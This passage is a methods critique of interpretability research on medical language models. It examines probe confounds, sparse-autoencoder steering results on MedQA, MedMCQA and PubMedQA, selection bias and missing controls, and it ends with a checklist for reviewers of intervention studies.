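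The probe may also have learned to detect who wrote the text. The physician wrote 92% of the hazardous vignettes, while 73% of the benign ones were real patient messages. A probe that only distinguished these two sources would reach an AUROC of 0.83. The team's probe reached 0.96 even at the earliest layer, so much of the signal may come from the wording rather than from anything the model computed about the danger. Training and testing the probe only on the physician's vignettes would be a fairer test.

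The claim that steering left 76% of the errors uncorrected does not hold, because many of the cases counted as errors were correct. The study also does not establish what the team calls "fundamental limitations" of steering, since it covers one task and two models of about 8 billion parameters. It does support the narrower conclusion that none of the four methods was shown to repair errors reliably.

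Ming Liu's results also support that narrower conclusion. Liu tested nine steering settings on the same Qwen model, and the changes in accuracy on MedQA's exam questions ranged from −0.9 to +0.8 percentage points. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the field should evaluate interpretability by how actionable it is. A null result can contribute to that evaluation only if the experiment could have detected a success.

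### SAE steering on medical exams

Liu and colleagues began by checking MedQA for errors. OpenAI's o1 model answered 63 of the benchmark's 1,273 test questions incorrectly in a single run. The team traced those 63 to their source websites and found that 26 (41%) of the questions were faulty. Fourteen lacked a figure needed to answer them, and the websites had since corrected ambiguities in the other 12. One corrected question, about a baby with a heart murmur, now mentions muscle spasms that point to the right diagnosis.

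A study that tried to repair the model's errors would have counted o1's answers to all 26 faulty questions as failures and credited any vector that happened to change those answers to match the key. The team checked only the questions o1 got wrong, so the full test probably contains more faulty questions.

The team then gave the remaining 37 questions to three other models, which answered between 38% and 49% correctly. On a fresh run, o1 might also have answered some of these questions correctly, so the results do not show that the other models handle hard questions better than o1.

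The steering experiment used R1-Llama-8B, one of the models in Fang and colleagues' study. The team trained an autoencoder at layer 19, using general conversations, reasoning traces and answers to questions from MedQA's training set. They then steered the model at two strengths on MedQA and two other medical tests.

| Accuracy | No steering | Strength 2 | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 56.8% | 59.7% | 58.9% |
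| MedMCQA | 50.5% | 52.2% | 52.5% |
| PubMedQA | 70.8% | 73.9% | 73.7% |

The team reports significant gains on MedQA and PubMedQA but not on MedMCQA. Regression to the mean cannot explain the gains, because the team compared accuracy over whole tests and did not select questions the model had failed. Results at the two strengths are similar, so choosing the better one adds little to the gains.

#### Which features produced the gain

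The team first ranked features by ReasonScore, a measure that Galichin and colleagues developed. The score is higher for features that are active within a few tokens of any of ten words typical of reasoning, especially if they respond to many of those words. This ranking does not use the model's accuracy, so it cannot inflate the result. The team then reviewed the 100 features with the highest scores.

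Liu and colleagues do not state which features produced the accuracy figures in the table. They say that they steered "top-performing features" and ranked features by accuracy after steering to see whether the same ones did well on all three tests. The figures are free of selection bias if they average over every feature chosen by ReasonScore, but the analysis is circular if they come from the features that scored best on the same test questions.

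Selection alone could produce a large apparent gain. Suppose none of 100 features has any effect, and a single run on MedQA has a reliability of 0.5, as in the 1,000-question example. Each feature's measured accuracy then has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, and the best five would seem to gain about 2 points on average, compared with the 2.9 points in the table. The published account does not show that this happened. The team could find out by naming the features, or by choosing them on MedQA's training questions and testing them once on the test questions.

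A study of the same model by Galichin and colleagues has a similar problem. They screened 46 features by steered accuracy on MATH-500, then reported gains on MATH-500 and two other tests. Their largest gain, 13.4 points, was on the 2024 AIME, which they didn't use for screening. But that gain amounts to only four of 30 problems and comes from the best of the seven features they list.

Agreement between tests could be evidence that some features really help. At strength 4, MedQA and MedMCQA shared 13 of their 20 best features. The team does not report how many features it ranked. If it ranked 100, chance would produce an overlap of about four, well below 13. If it ranked only 30, chance would produce about 13. Even an overlap larger than chance would produce could arise because some features reliably do harm and the rest have no effect.

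#### Missing controls

The team did not steer with random features, leaving that comparison to future work. Ming Liu's MedQA results suggest the comparison matters. In a different Llama model, erasing each of ten random directions changed accuracy by 0.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8. If random features had a similar spread in R1-Llama-8B, the best of ten would gain about 3 points, as much as the reported improvement.

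Longer reasoning is another possible explanation. At strength 2, the model wrote 12% more reasoning tokens on MedQA and 29% more on PubMedQA. Liu and colleagues argue that length was not responsible, because longer answers were no more likely to be correct. But models often write more about harder questions, which could hide a benefit from the extra thinking. Their better argument is that strength 4 made the reasoning much longer without improving accuracy further on MedQA or PubMedQA. Budget Forcing, or a prompt that produced equally long answers, would test this explanation directly.

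The features' labels are also uncertain. Two reviewers grouped the top 15 features under headings such as "protocol alignment" and matched these to the kinds of errors o1 had made. The team acknowledges that a match does not show that the feature corrects that kind of error. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give another reason for caution. They examined 100 apparent reasoning features at the same layer of the same model, using a different autoencoder and selection method. Inserting a few words associated with a feature into text without reasoning activated 77 of the features in one data set and 59 in another.

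#### Breaks and uncertainty

A gain of 2.9 points on MedQA means 37 more correct answers, but the team does not report how many answers steering corrected and how many it broke. Ming Liu found that steering could change 38% to 56% of the answers on this test while accuracy stayed level or fell. Liu and colleagues checked for one side effect by having another model count false claims in the reasoning. At strength 2, these rose significantly on MedMCQA, from 2.20 to 2.38 per answer, and did not change significantly on the other two tests.

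The statistical tests probably treat several answers to the same question as independent cases. The 95% interval for MedQA at strength 2 runs from 58.4% to 61.0%, about half the width expected from one answer to each of 1,273 questions. The published statistic for the test of reasoning length is also too large for 1,273 pairs and requires at least 3,467. The extra answers may come from steering with several features in turn. If the accuracy tests also used these answers without accounting for clustering, their p-values are too small.

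### A checklist for reviewers

Reviewers can put the same questions to any paper that claims an intervention repairs a model's failures, or that it does not.

| Question | What the paper should report | What to do if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How did the researchers choose the failures? | Runs per case, decoding settings and grading rule | Read the result as an apparent repair rate |
| Are the failures real? | A hand-checked sample of failures and of repairs | Ask for a second grading of the saved outputs |
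| Would the failures have recovered anyway? | Fresh unsteered runs with the same settings and number of tries | Use the weakest intervention as a rough substitute |
| Which cases produced the direction? | Cases separate from the test | Ask for a new vector that leaves out the test cases |
| Which cases decided the layer and strength? | Separate tuning cases, and results for every setting | Estimate how well the best of that many inert settings would do |
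| How did the researchers pick the features? | The number tried, the selection rule, and the features behind each result | Ask for one new test of the named features |
| Did the edit reach the model? | A positive control that is known to work | Do not treat a null result as evidence against the method |
| Would another edit do as well? | Many random directions or features, with matched dose and tuning | Compare at the nearest strength that both received |
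| Would a prompt do as well? | A tuned prompt, compared at equal tries and equal tokens | Limit the claim to causes, not practical value |
| What did the intervention break? | Changes in both directions over all cases, including harmless lookalikes | Work out how many breaks would cancel the gain |
| How certain is the result? | Intervals that treat each question as one case | Recalculate from the number of separate questions |
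| When did the researchers fix the plan? | A dated plan and a list of departures from it | Treat the result as exploratory |
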